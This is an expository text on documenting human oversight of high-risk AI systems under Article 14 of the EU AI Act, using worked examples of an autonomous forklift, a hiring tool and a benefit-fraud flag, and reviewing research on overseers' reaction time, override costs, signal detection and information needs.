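| Option | Who may use it, and how | By when | What happens next | What cannot be undone | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not use | Supervisor; leave the key switch off | Before the shift | Human drivers take the route | Nothing | Shift manager |
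| Disregard | Supervisor; check the aisle in person | Before sending anyone into it | The truck keeps moving | Anything the truck does meanwhile | Workers near the aisle |
| Override | Trained operator; take over by remote control | Allow four seconds to gain control | The truck obeys the operator until she hands control back | Movements before the takeover | Supervisor |
| Reverse | Trained operator; select "return load" | Before another load takes the space | The truck carries the pallet back | Damage and injuries | Stock office |
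| Stop | Anyone nearby; press the red button | Before the truck's braking point | The truck brakes and holds its load | A collision that has already happened | Supervisor; also the provider after a near miss |

The column on who may act deserves care because the person who notices a problem often lacks the authority to stop it. In an example by Gaube and colleagues, an AI system scores recorded job interviews. The hiring manager may ignore a score and judge the applicant independently, but only a technician or a compliance officer may stop the system. The manager reports problems to them. The example gives no deadline for a response, so a manager who reports a fault could not tell from it how long scoring might continue. It also does not cover applicants whom the firm has already turned down.

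### Starting again after a stop

The US military has had a rule on operating procedures for much longer than the EU has. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09*, required an interface with "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". The 2023 edition, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, keeps this clause. It also calls for an interface that trained operators can easily understand, for example one that clearly indicates which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform.

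This clause covers activation as well as deactivation, whereas Article 14 mentions only stopping the system. In the warehouse, if the instructions don't say who may restart the forklift and what that person must check first, an impatient driver may reset it with the same fault still present. The directive also refers to "functions", so an operator might be able to switch off one function and leave the others running. Article 14 allows this too, through its general power to intervene in the system's operation, but it doesn't require a procedure for each function.

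An operator may be able to switch a weapon off without having to approve each shot. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon system that can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated, including one that an operator supervises and can override. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 edition of the Pentagon's directive, points out that the directive did not require a "human in the loop" and that the phrase never appeared in the department's policy.

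The 2023 wording of these rules may already be out of date. In early June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

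*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, says the revised US targeting doctrine, approved in April, anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If a person only monitors the system, however, the action goes ahead unless she intervenes, and a procedure for deactivating the system is useful only if she has time to follow it.

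### Whether there is time to act

An overseer can prevent harm only if she can notice the problem, decide what to do and do it before it is too late for the system to respond:

time until harm − time the system needs to respond ≥ time to notice + time to decide + time to act

Suppose the forklift is moving at 2 metres per second towards a worker 6 metres away, and its cameras have missed him. It will reach him in 3 seconds. Its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 1 metre to stop, and the brakes must come on within 2.5 seconds to avoid hitting him. The supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to notice, half a second to decide and 1 second to press the stop button, so she presses it after 3 seconds, just as the forklift hits the worker.

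At 1 metre per second, the truck needs only 25 centimetres to stop, and the supervisor has 5.75 seconds to react. A lower speed limit would therefore protect the worker more than a better button would. The calculation assumes the supervisor is watching the truck, but Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. If she looks up every 10 seconds, even the slower truck could reach the worker before she sees the danger. The document should state the reaction time the provider assumed and whether it tested this on people who had been watching for an hour.

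Even when a system is slow, the person overseeing it can run out of time to intervene. Suppose the CV tool has 240 rejections waiting at nine in the morning and sends them at six in the evening. The recruiter needs four minutes to check each one. She has time to correct any single mistake, but checking all 240 would take 16 hours, and working without a break she could check only 135 in the nine hours available. Punzi and colleagues ask providers which limits on delays, workload or queues are needed to guarantee timely intervention. For this tool, the answer might be a daily maximum for each recruiter, or a rule that it sends no rejection until someone has checked it.

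The draft standard has a heading for cases where no one can react fast enough, "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". Whatever the clause under it eventually requires, the document should tell the overseer plainly when intervention is impossible, and include a figure. For the forklift, it could say, "Above 1.7 metres per second, a supervisor cannot prevent a collision with a person six metres ahead." It should then name the automatic safeguard that has to prevent the collision instead, such as a laser scanner that triggers the brakes, and state the conditions in which that safeguard fails, such as when someone is crouching below the beam. The provider should not count the stop button as protection against this kind of collision.

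The supervisor can still set the speed limit, close an aisle before the truck enters it and review near misses afterwards. Article 14(1) requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, so a provider can't omit oversight by declaring it impossible. The draft has separate headings for continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and retrospective review, which suggests that the committee does not expect all oversight to happen in real time. But a later review can't protect a worker who is in the aisle now, so if neither a person nor an automatic safeguard can prevent a serious injury, the instructions should exclude that use.

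### What the provider builds and what it leaves to the deployer

Under Article 14(3), the provider identifies the oversight measures before it supplies the system. It builds some into the system, when technically feasible, and may identify others for the deployer to carry out. The Act allows either kind or both, in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The forklift's manufacturer, for example, would build in the stop button and the speed limiter, and leave the warehouse to mark out walkways and train a supervisor.

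Whether a provider builds in a measure or leaves it to the deployer affects who pays for it. The provider of the CV tool could spend a month programming a function that holds rejections until a recruiter releases them. Or it could write "the deployer shall ensure that a second recruiter reviews all rejections" and leave the deployer to pay perhaps two salaries. Punzi and colleagues ask providers to show that the measures they leave to deployers are appropriate and feasible, and to supply instructions for carrying them out. Their questions have no legal force, but an assessor could put them to a provider.

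The draft standard has one heading on the conditions for leaving measures to the deployer and another on "Limitations on residual risk", so it may restrict how much risk a provider can pass to the deployer. According to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a summary from a German technical association, the standard will also cover the information in the instructions about these measures and about the competence the deployer's staff need.

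A vague division of tasks can harm the overseer. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* observes that if the technology causes harm, it will matter how closely a person followed the instructions. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for failures that designers or organisations caused. An instruction such as "Monitor the system and intervene where necessary" would let a provider blame the supervisor for almost any collision. An entry with a name, a procedure and a realistic time limit also shows what the supervisor could not have prevented.

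### Two people for a biometric match

The Act itself prescribes a check for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Under Recital 73, they may come from the same organisation or different ones, and one of them may be the person operating the system.

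The value of the second person depends on the two reviewers checking each match "separately". Suppose each reviewer accepts 10% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will accept only 1%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and always agrees, the figure stays at 10%. The real figure would probably be somewhere in between, because both are looking at the same blurred photograph. The draft standard has headings on the independence of reviewers and on technical means of preventing the use of unreviewed matches. The document should record whether the second reviewer can see the first verdict, and that no action may be taken if the reviewers disagree, since the Act requires both to confirm.

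The two-person check has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but it applies only where EU or national law treats the check as disproportionate. In these settings, a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. A police force that relies on the exception should state the legal basis in its procedures, along with any check that replaces the second reviewer. Otherwise an officer trained under the general rule may assume that a colleague has already looked at the match.

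### When using the override costs too much

Even if all of this documentation is in order, the recruiter might still not use the override in practice. She may have a target for the number of applications she processes, too many applications to read, or a duty to justify each departure from the ranking but not each agreement with it. Under any of these pressures, she would learn within a few weeks to agree with the ranking.

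When overriding an AI system takes longer than accepting its output, a reviewer may not have time to correct every error she finds. Suppose she has to process 100 ranked applications in a seven-hour day. Accepting a rank takes three minutes, while overriding one takes eight because she must write a justification and get a signature. Accepting every rank would take five hours. Each override adds five minutes, so she has time for 24. If 30 ranks are wrong, at least six errors will stand even if she spots them all.

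Gaube and colleagues cite earlier research to raise the concern that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly instead of examining them. They also warn that oversight can become symbolic and create an illusion of control. In their hiring example, overseers may miss bad scores because they have many applicants and too little time. In their air traffic control example, oversight may fail because of the controllers' workload. When they filled in their template for the hiring case, they also found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. These mechanisms are plausible, but the co-authors wrote the examples as illustrations, which don't measure how many overrides a target or a form prevents.

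The duty to justify an override is worth keeping. Overseers make mistakes and have biases of their own, as Gaube and colleagues point out, and a record of reasons helps a firm find both bad overrides and recurring faults in the tool. A deployer could lighten the duty by replacing the essay with a short list of reasons and dropping the signature for routine cases. If an override then took five minutes, the recruiter would have time for 60 a day. The deployer could also ask her to justify a random sample of the ranks she accepted, so that agreeing is no longer always the easier choice.

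Documentation can make an unrealistic target harder to defend, even though it can't change the target. The provider can measure how long real recruiters take to override the system and put the result in the instructions, along with the largest workload at which oversight still works. Because the deployer must take measures to use the system according to its instructions, a manager who sets a target above that limit would have to explain why. Punzi and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence, such as drills or usability studies showing that overseers can detect anomalies and override or stop the system. The deployer's own procedures can also state that overrides do not count against anyone's target, and name someone recruiters can contact if they do.

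The logs can show how often staff use the override, but the count is hard to interpret alone. No overrides in 5,000 rankings could mean that the tool is excellent or that staff are afraid to fill in the override form. To find out, the firm could have a second recruiter assess 100 of those applicants without seeing their ranks. If she would have moved 15 of them and the first recruiter moved none, the firm should review those 15 files and then check whether its targets discourage overrides.

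## What a person needs to know to override correctly

To override correctly, a person needs to know how likely the output is to be wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. The caseworker's decision about a fraud flag is simple enough to work through with numbers.

### The threshold for stopping a payment

Let *s* be the cost of stopping a legitimate claim, *p* the cost of paying a fraudulent one, and *q* the probability that the claim in front of her is fraudulent. If she stops the payment, she makes a mistake only when the claim is legitimate, so her expected cost is (1 − *q*) × *s*. If she pays, her expected cost is *q* × *p*. Stopping is cheaper when

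(1 − *q*) × *s* < *q* × *p*, which means *q* > *s* / (*s* + *p*).

If both mistakes are equally bad, she should stop a claim when fraud is more likely than not. If stopping an honest claim is nine times as bad, because the claimant may lose his home, she should stop it only when she is more than 90% sure of fraud. The city has to decide how bad each mistake is, because that is a matter of policy. She needs the documentation to help her estimate *q*.

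Suppose the benefits office has investigated 1,000 past claims and now has the figures for self-employed people that the developer never collected. Fifty of the claims were fraudulent.

| Claimants | Claims | Fraudulent claims flagged | Legitimate claims flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 200 | 8 | 57 | 12% |
| All others | 800 | 32 | 38 | 46% |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 95 | 30% |

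Of the 135 claims the tool flagged, 40 were fraudulent, so its positive predictive value, the share of flagged claims that really are fraudulent, is 30%. Its accuracy is much higher, at 89.5%, mainly because it also counts the 855 legitimate claims that the tool correctly left unflagged. A caseworker who reads the accuracy figure could easily think that nine flags in ten are correct, but most of the claims behind that figure are ones she isn't deciding about.

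Now suppose that stopping a legitimate claim costs 1 and paying a fraudulent one costs 2, so she should stop a claim only if the chance of fraud is above one third. If she knows only that 30% of flags are right, she clears them all and pays 40 fraudulent claims, at a cost of 80. If she has the group figures, she clears the flags on self-employed claimants, of which 12% are right, and stops the other flagged claims, of which 46% are fraudulent. She then pays 8 fraudulent claims, which cost 16, and stops 38 legitimate ones, which cost 38, for a total of 54.

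The group figures help only because they change what she does. If paying a fraudulent claim cost less than about 1.2 times as much as stopping a legitimate one, she should clear every flag in both groups. If it cost more than about 7.1 times as much, she should stop every flagged claim. In either case, a table of group figures would make the instructions longer without improving any decision.

The example makes several assumptions:

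- She has no evidence besides the flag and the claimant's group.
- She can only stop the claim or pay it.
- Each kind of mistake costs the same for every claimant, although a missed payment hurts some people far more than others.
- Future claims resemble the past 1,000.
- The office knows the truth about all of them. An office that investigates only flagged claims would never find the ten fraudulent ones that the tool missed. Those ten add 20 to the cost whatever she does with the flags.

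Using the group figures may also be unlawful or unfair. Under the cheaper policy, an honest shop assistant who is flagged loses his payment, while a flagged self-employed joiner keeps his. If the city had divided claimants by nationality or sex, acting on the figures could well be discrimination, and employment status may be closely related to either. But ignoring the groups doesn't make the tool treat them equally, because it flags about 30% of honest self-employed claimants and about 5% of other honest claimants.

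She can avoid much of this problem by getting more evidence. Suppose she asks all 135 flagged claimants to document their income. In both groups, 80% of the honest claimants send genuine papers and 20% of the fraudulent ones send forged papers that she accepts. She pays the 84 people who send papers, 8 of whom are fraudulent, and stops payment to the 51 who don't, 19 of whom are honest. The cost falls to 35, not counting her time on the phone. The group figures would no longer change any of her decisions, because in both groups the probability of fraud is below one third for those with papers and above one third for those without. An instruction to ask for papers is therefore more useful here than the group table, and it applies the same rule to everyone. The rule would be less fair if honest self-employed people found it harder to prove their income.

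The 30% figure depends on how common fraud is, so a provider can't print it in the instructions for all its customers. This tool catches 80% of fraudulent claims and flags 10% of legitimate ones. If the provider had tested it on equal numbers of each, 89% of its flags would have been right. The instructions should therefore give both rates, broken down by group where Article 13's entry on group performance applies, and explain how the deployer can combine them with the share of its own claims that are fraudulent.

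### Detecting errors and being willing to intervene

The caseworker also reads the file and judges whether the flag is right. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing such judgments with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence. Here the "signal" is an error in the system's output. The theory separates an overseer's sensitivity, or how well she detects errors, from her response bias, or how readily she reports an error given the evidence she perceives.

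In the simplest version, each file contains some amount of evidence that the flag is wrong. The amounts follow one bell curve for wrong flags and another, lower on the scale but equally wide, for right ones. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The overseer overrides a flag when the evidence passes her cut-off. If *H* is the share of wrong flags she overrides and *F* the share of right flags she overrides, then

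*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)],

where z converts a share into standard deviations. The value *c* measures response bias, and a positive value means that she is reluctant to override. These invented figures show how two warnings could affect her:

| What she has read | Wrong flags she overrides | Right flags she overrides | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Response bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
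| Nothing | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 |
| "The tool makes mistakes" | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| "The tool treats irregular income as concealment; compare deposits with invoices" | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |

Both warnings lead her to correct more wrong flags. The general warning makes her readier to override any flag, so she also clears more fraudulent claims. The specific warning gives her something to look for in the file, so she clears fewer fraudulent claims. A general warning might also make her read more carefully, which would make her slightly better at telling wrong flags from correct ones, but it doesn't point her to any particular evidence.

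Whether a change in response bias alone helps depends on how often the tool is wrong. In the city, where 95 of the 135 flags were wrong, the general warning lowers the total cost of her decisions on flagged claims by about a tenth, using the costs above. If only 20 of the flags were wrong, the same warning would raise the cost by about two thirds. Adding "always treat results with caution" to the instructions of an accurate tool may therefore make its users' decisions worse. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports experiments that compare a general message of this kind with a stated error percentage.

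Group figures fall somewhere between the two kinds of warning. They give her a reason to use a different cut-off for joiners than for shop assistants, which improves her decisions overall, but they don't help her tell an honest joiner from a fraudulent one.

Langer and colleagues apply the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, and point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. A flag is inaccurate if the claim is honest, which an investigation can usually establish. Unfairness is harder to establish. The city's tool is unfair to the self-employed if the standard is that honest people in every group should run the same risk of a flag, but it may be fair if the standard is that two files with the same entries should be treated alike. Caseworkers told to "watch for unfair results" must each pick a standard, so two of them could give opposite answers about the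 same flag.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Knowing when to override is only part of what an overseer needs. According to Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, the main objective of oversight is to reduce risk, and a person achieves this if and only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power.* She can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does an office that ignores her objections by default.
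- *Epistemic access.* She knows enough about her decision situation, including what the system is doing, which risks exist, how she can intervene and what the intervention would lead to.
- *Self-control.* She can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted, or whose job is so dull that her mind wanders, may lack this.
- *Fitting intentions.* She wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other people's interests. A caseworker who dislikes the self-employed could have all the necessary knowledge and use it against them.

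Documentation mainly improves the overseer's epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues discuss 16 factors that help or hinder oversight. Training the overseer can help with all four conditions, whereas features that make a system or its inputs and outputs easier to understand help only with epistemic access. Documentation that lists the intervention options also adds a little to causal power, but it can't reduce the overseer's fatigue.

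Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge is sufficient, because it depends on the context. The threshold offers one way to be more precise. The caseworker knows enough about the tool's errors when a better figure would not change her decision. With costs of 1 and 2 and no papers from the claimant, the overall figure of 30% isn't enough, because the group figures would lead her to stop 70 claims that she now pays. Once she has asked for papers, the overall figure is enough, because the group figures would no longer change her decisions.

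The document also has to suit what its reader already knows. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes between domain experts, who can judge outputs from their own field, and oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. The caseworker knows the benefit rules better than the software firm does, so she needs to learn which kinds of income the tool misreads, not what counts as income.

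Sterz and colleagues also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, though they caution against carrying this over into law. On their account, a caseworker told only that the system is "89.5% accurate" may not be morally responsible for the wrong flags she accepts. The conditions may also affect one another, at least in how people perceive their own situation. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice before a drone crash felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than participants who had one.

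### Green's case against relying on overseers

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that people can do what oversight policies ask of them. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. His argument against all three approaches has six steps:

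1. Policies allow governments to use fallible algorithms for serious decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. The condition protects the public only if that person can recognise bad outputs and improve on them.
3. Most research finds that people can't do this reliably.
4. Human oversight therefore fails to provide the protection that the policies promise.
5. The promise still gives officials and the public a false sense of security, and it moves the blame for errors from agency leaders and vendors to frontline staff.
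6. These policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms without fixing them.

Most of the evidence supports the third step. Green cites research in which people followed wrong advice and rejected good advice, and in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions did override risk scores, but often to detain people the tool had recommended for release.

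In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, when sentencing, but required a list of concerns about the tool to accompany each score. Green objects that the court gave judges conflicting guidance by praising risk scores as reliable while also warning that they could contain errors and bias. In signal detection terms, such a list could make a judge warier of every score, but it would not help her find the wrong ones unless it described something she could check in a defendant's file.

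Green also raises an objection that better documentation could not answer. He argues that some uses of algorithms would be unjust even if the outputs were accurate and the overseers excellent, because those uses violate rights or expand surveillance. In those cases, good oversight would make it harder to argue that an agency should not use the system at all.

He would keep the human but require an agency to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm, and to show by experiment that people can oversee it as planned. The public or an elected body would then review the report and could reject it. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it.

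This proposal would change who reads the documentation of limitations. A city council that saw the 12% figure for self-employed claimants could refuse to buy the tool, or require the software firm to stop showing flags on claims from that group. When no other evidence is available, switching off those flags has the same cost of 54 as giving the caseworker the group figures, and it works even if she has never read the instructions. If a provider can remove a known weakness from the system, doing so is better than asking an overseer to remember it.

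### Replies to Green

One reply is that the evidence is less one-sided than the third step suggests. Green himself mentions a study of a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Sterz and colleagues describe the research on human oversight as mixed and cite other cases in which operators caught a system's mistakes. Green also groups the studies by the kind of oversight that policies demand, not by what the overseers knew about the tool's errors. A caseworker who has only an overall accuracy figure will make bad overrides for the reason shown above, so her failure leaves open whether she would succeed with better information.

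Better working methods might also help. Green calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question and lists several promising ideas, including having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this with 48 doctors and final-year medical students, who classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 2026). Deciding first did not improve their results overall. In the last of four rounds, when every AI recommendation was wrong, those who had judged the sound first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. One small laboratory experiment doesn't settle the matter, but it is evidence against treating this method as an easy fix.

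Another reply is that oversight can do more than correct errors. According to a commentary by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Crootof, Kaminski and Price identify eight roles for a person in the loop in a 2023 paper, including correcting the system's errors and limiting the harm from bad outcomes. A caseworker who never spots a wrong flag may still prevent an eviction by arranging an emergency payment. This weakens Green's second step somewhat, but it is little help to a city that bought the tool on the understanding that staff would catch its errors.

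A third reply is about institutional design. Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as one part of a larger system for managing risk. Their layers of oversight range from checks on single outputs to the enforcement of legal and contractual duties, so the public's protection no longer depends on one person recognising a bad output. The city could plan for caseworkers who are careless, biased or wrong by having an independent team re-examine a random sample of their decisions. It could also publish the error rates and give the team the power to suspend the tool.

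This is close to Green's conclusion, since he also wants institutions to take responsibility. The main difference is that Green presumes oversight is ineffective and would bar the agency from using the algorithm until the agency shows otherwise, so untested institutional layers wouldn't satisfy him.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources and must cover many different settings. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that the ability to oversee a system can't be seen in its output. An authority can observe that someone assigned and trained an overseer, but he considers this a poor proxy. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but his point seems right. Green would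 use fewer resources by testing lay people in a laboratory first and practitioners only afterwards. Because the tool can stop people's rent money, it seems reasonable to ask the city at least to test whether its caseworkers reject more wrong flags than right ones.

There is also disagreement about what such a test should measure. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. In the first round of their study, the AI was right 90% of the time and participants using it were right 81% of the time, so oversight failed the first standard while the AI was working well. A provider could report success under one standard and leave out failure under the other, so the instructions should specify which standard a test used.

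### What no document can supply

A document can't tell overseers everything they need to know, because the provider cannot describe failures it doesn't know about. Testing reduces the number of unknown failures, but a test that finds no failures doesn't prove there are none. If a provider tests 300 claims from taxi drivers and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at a 95% confidence level. That limit applies only to the kind of claim tested. A long list of known failures may also mislead the caseworker if she assumes that anything not on it is safe. The provider can reduce this danger by also listing what it tested and how many cases it used, so that she can see when a claim falls outside the tests.

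Conditions may also change after the provider has written the document, which can make its figures wrong even if nobody alters the tool. Suppose the share of fraudulent claims in the city falls from 5% to 2%, while the tool still catches 80% of them and flags 10% of legitimate claims. Only 14% of its flags are then right, not the published 30%. If the share of fraud rises to 10%, 47% of flags are right, and a caseworker with no other evidence should stop every flagged claim instead of clearing every one.

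She would be unlikely to notice such a change in her own claims. If fraud falls to 2%, the tool flags 114 claims in every 1,000 instead of 135, so someone who handles 20 claims a day would see 2.3 flags a day instead of 2.7. Gaube and colleagues note that some signals appear only in aggregate. The office can see them in its citywide figures, so the instructions should specify what the office must count, how often, and which result should lead it to suspend the tool.

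People can fail to notice even large changes in the reliability of a system they are using. Schlicker and colleagues told their participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and zero over four rounds of ten recordings. Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them also classified each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those unaided answers did not get significantly worse. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned on their own that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked about changes. The decline was faster than most real ones would be, and the last round also paired sounds with the wrong images, so the percentages may not apply in a clinic.

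Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure may have led participants to doubt themselves rather than the AI. Every participant received the figure, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better without it. The possibility is still a good reason to date every performance figure and state when it no longer holds.

Finally, a document describes kinds of cases, so it can't identify the error in a single one. The group table shows that 8 of the 65 flagged self-employed claimants were fraudulent, but the caseworker can't tell from it whether the joiner resembles those eight or the other 57. For that she needs signs from the case itself. Gaube and colleagues list several that a system could display, such as a valid estimate of its own confidence, a breach of a rule in the field, or a mismatch between the case and the training data. The screen could also show, for instance,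 that the joiner's deposits match his tax return.

Software can also look for such signs while the system is running. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a monitor that alerts the user to potentially unfair outputs. Users would at least know when an output needs checking, and with experience they might learn to predict where the system tends to be unfair. But the monitor will miss some errors and raise false alarms, so its provider would have to document its error rates too.

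## What decision-makers say they need

People who oversee an AI system's outputs may ask for information that theory doesn't suggest they need. For *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for particular results, the pathologists wanted an introduction to the system as a whole, covering its strengths and limitations, its point of view and what its developers had optimised it for.

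### How the system compares with a colleague

In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) report that pathologists compared what they wanted to know about an AI system with what they know about a colleague whose second opinion they seek, such as the standards she applies and how closely her judgments match their own. For an AI system, the equivalent includes who labelled the training images and whether it tends to grade cancers strictly or leniently. If a pathologist knows that a system tends to grade too severely, she can check its severe grades more carefully than its mild ones.

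The 2021 paper describes how a Google team wrote training materials for a system that grades prostate cancer. Standard performance metrics didn't help pathologists decide when to rely on the system, partly because they didn't know their own error rates on the same kinds of case. The team compared the model with general pathologists and found that it was especially helpful in telling grade group 1, the mildest, from grade group 2. The team therefore advised pathologists who are unsure between the two groups to consider the AI's suggestion carefully when it chooses group 1, to avoid grading too high. A list of the system's limitations would have left out this advice, because it would only cover when to doubt the system.

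Doctors in the Netherlands had similar trouble with metrics. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts, held between August and November 2024. One clinician said that a model with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.88 still isn't good if its balance between sensitivity and specificity (roughly, between missed cases and false alarms) is wrong for the question at hand. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Clinicians also wanted to know when a result was good enough to base a treatment on, which depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is as well as on the metric.

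### What the system cannot see

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child maltreatment hotline decide which reports to investigate with the help of a score from 1 to 20 that predicts a child's risk of being placed in care. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors there. The staff often had information that the model lacked. In one case, they overrode a score that seemed high mainly because the record included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, they sent a low-scoring case for investigation because the caller had described worrying details about a visiting relative.

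To correct a score in this way, staff need to know what it already takes into account, and most knew very little about that. The county publishes the tool's documentation online but deliberately gave its workers minimal information, because the tool's designers and administrators feared that staff would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted.

The workers learned what they could about the tool by experimenting. Call screeners bet on what a score would be before they ran it. Some staff ran it with and without a particular relative to see how much that person changed the result. Their conclusions were often right, but not always. They believed that more people on a report meant a higher score, which was true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but the model gave the number of children a negative weight. One screener said the allegations had no effect, then saw the score rise after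 adding new ones. A supervisor saw scores change for no apparent reason when rerunning the tool, once from 14 to 7.

Many of the workers wanted to know which factors the model used and how it weighted them. Some also asked which people on a report had contributed to the score, and one wondered whether dead relatives counted toward it. Some asked whether the tool used databases they couldn't easily open.

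The county had some reason to worry that workers would manipulate the score. One worker believed that the type of allegation affected the score and was reluctant to enter too many allegations if they would raise it unfairly. But withholding the documentation had evidently not prevented this, and it left the worker acting on a guess about how the score worked.

The Dutch clinicians were more concerned about gaps in the training data. They wanted to know where the patients came from, how many there were and whom the developers had excluded, so they could judge whether the model suited a given patient. One mentioned a model that doesn't apply to pregnant women or to people with a body mass index over 30. Clinicians treated a large number of training patients as a sign of reliability, but that can mislead, because 50,000 patients from a very different population may be less relevant than 2,000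 similar ones.

### Who answers questions

Some questions are easier to ask a person than to look up. Winecoff and Bogen report that many AI practitioners read documentation only briefly before seeking clarification in a meeting or discussion. The hotline staff in Allegheny County could submit questions and feedback through a field in the tool, but told Kawakami and colleagues that they rarely got useful answers. They felt some replies were dismissive or even hostile, and one worker described being told why the score was right after all. Some had given up sending feedback.

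They also faced pressure to agree with the tool. A supervisor who wanted to close a case with a score of 18 or more had to explain the override in writing, and an analytics team discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings. Some workers said this pressure sometimes led them to follow a score against their own judgment. Some also wanted help justifying decisions to the people affected, including the caseworkers who investigate and don't see the score. Better documentation of the model could help with that, but it wouldn't remove the pressure to agree.

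### Before first use, during a case and after an update

Some information is useful before anyone sees an output. A team at Duke University built a model that predicts whether a patient will die during a hospital stay, intending it to prompt early conversations about the goals of care. During discussions of how to use it, someone asked whether it could also help decide who goes to intensive care. That would have been dangerous, since a patient's predicted risk may be low because similar patients in the training data received intensive treatment.

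*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) presents the "Model Facts" label, a one-page summary for clinicians based on product information for food, drugs and devices. The example label, for a model that predicts sepsis, includes directions for use and warnings as well as performance figures. One warning is not to use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, a study of a mortality model, contains a similar sheet with a warning against using the score to prioritise patients for intensive care.

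Sendak and colleagues wrote a perspective article, not a user study, and said that the "Model Facts" label needed rigorous testing. Duke has since adopted Model Facts sheets for its machine learning projects, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*.

Mingels and colleagues showed participants a model card, a Model Facts label and a completed TRIPOD-AI checklist, a standard for reporting prediction models in scientific papers. Participants liked the first page of the Model Facts label best and the model card least, but they thought the label lacked important information about the training data, such as the number of patients. Everyone saw the three documents in the same order, which may have influenced their preferences.

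People want less to read while they are working on a case. One screener in Allegheny County suggested showing the three factors that most influenced the score. Others wanted to change an entry and see how the result changed. *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* reports focus groups with critical care nurses and physicians, whose information needs depended on their role and on how much they knew about predictive models.

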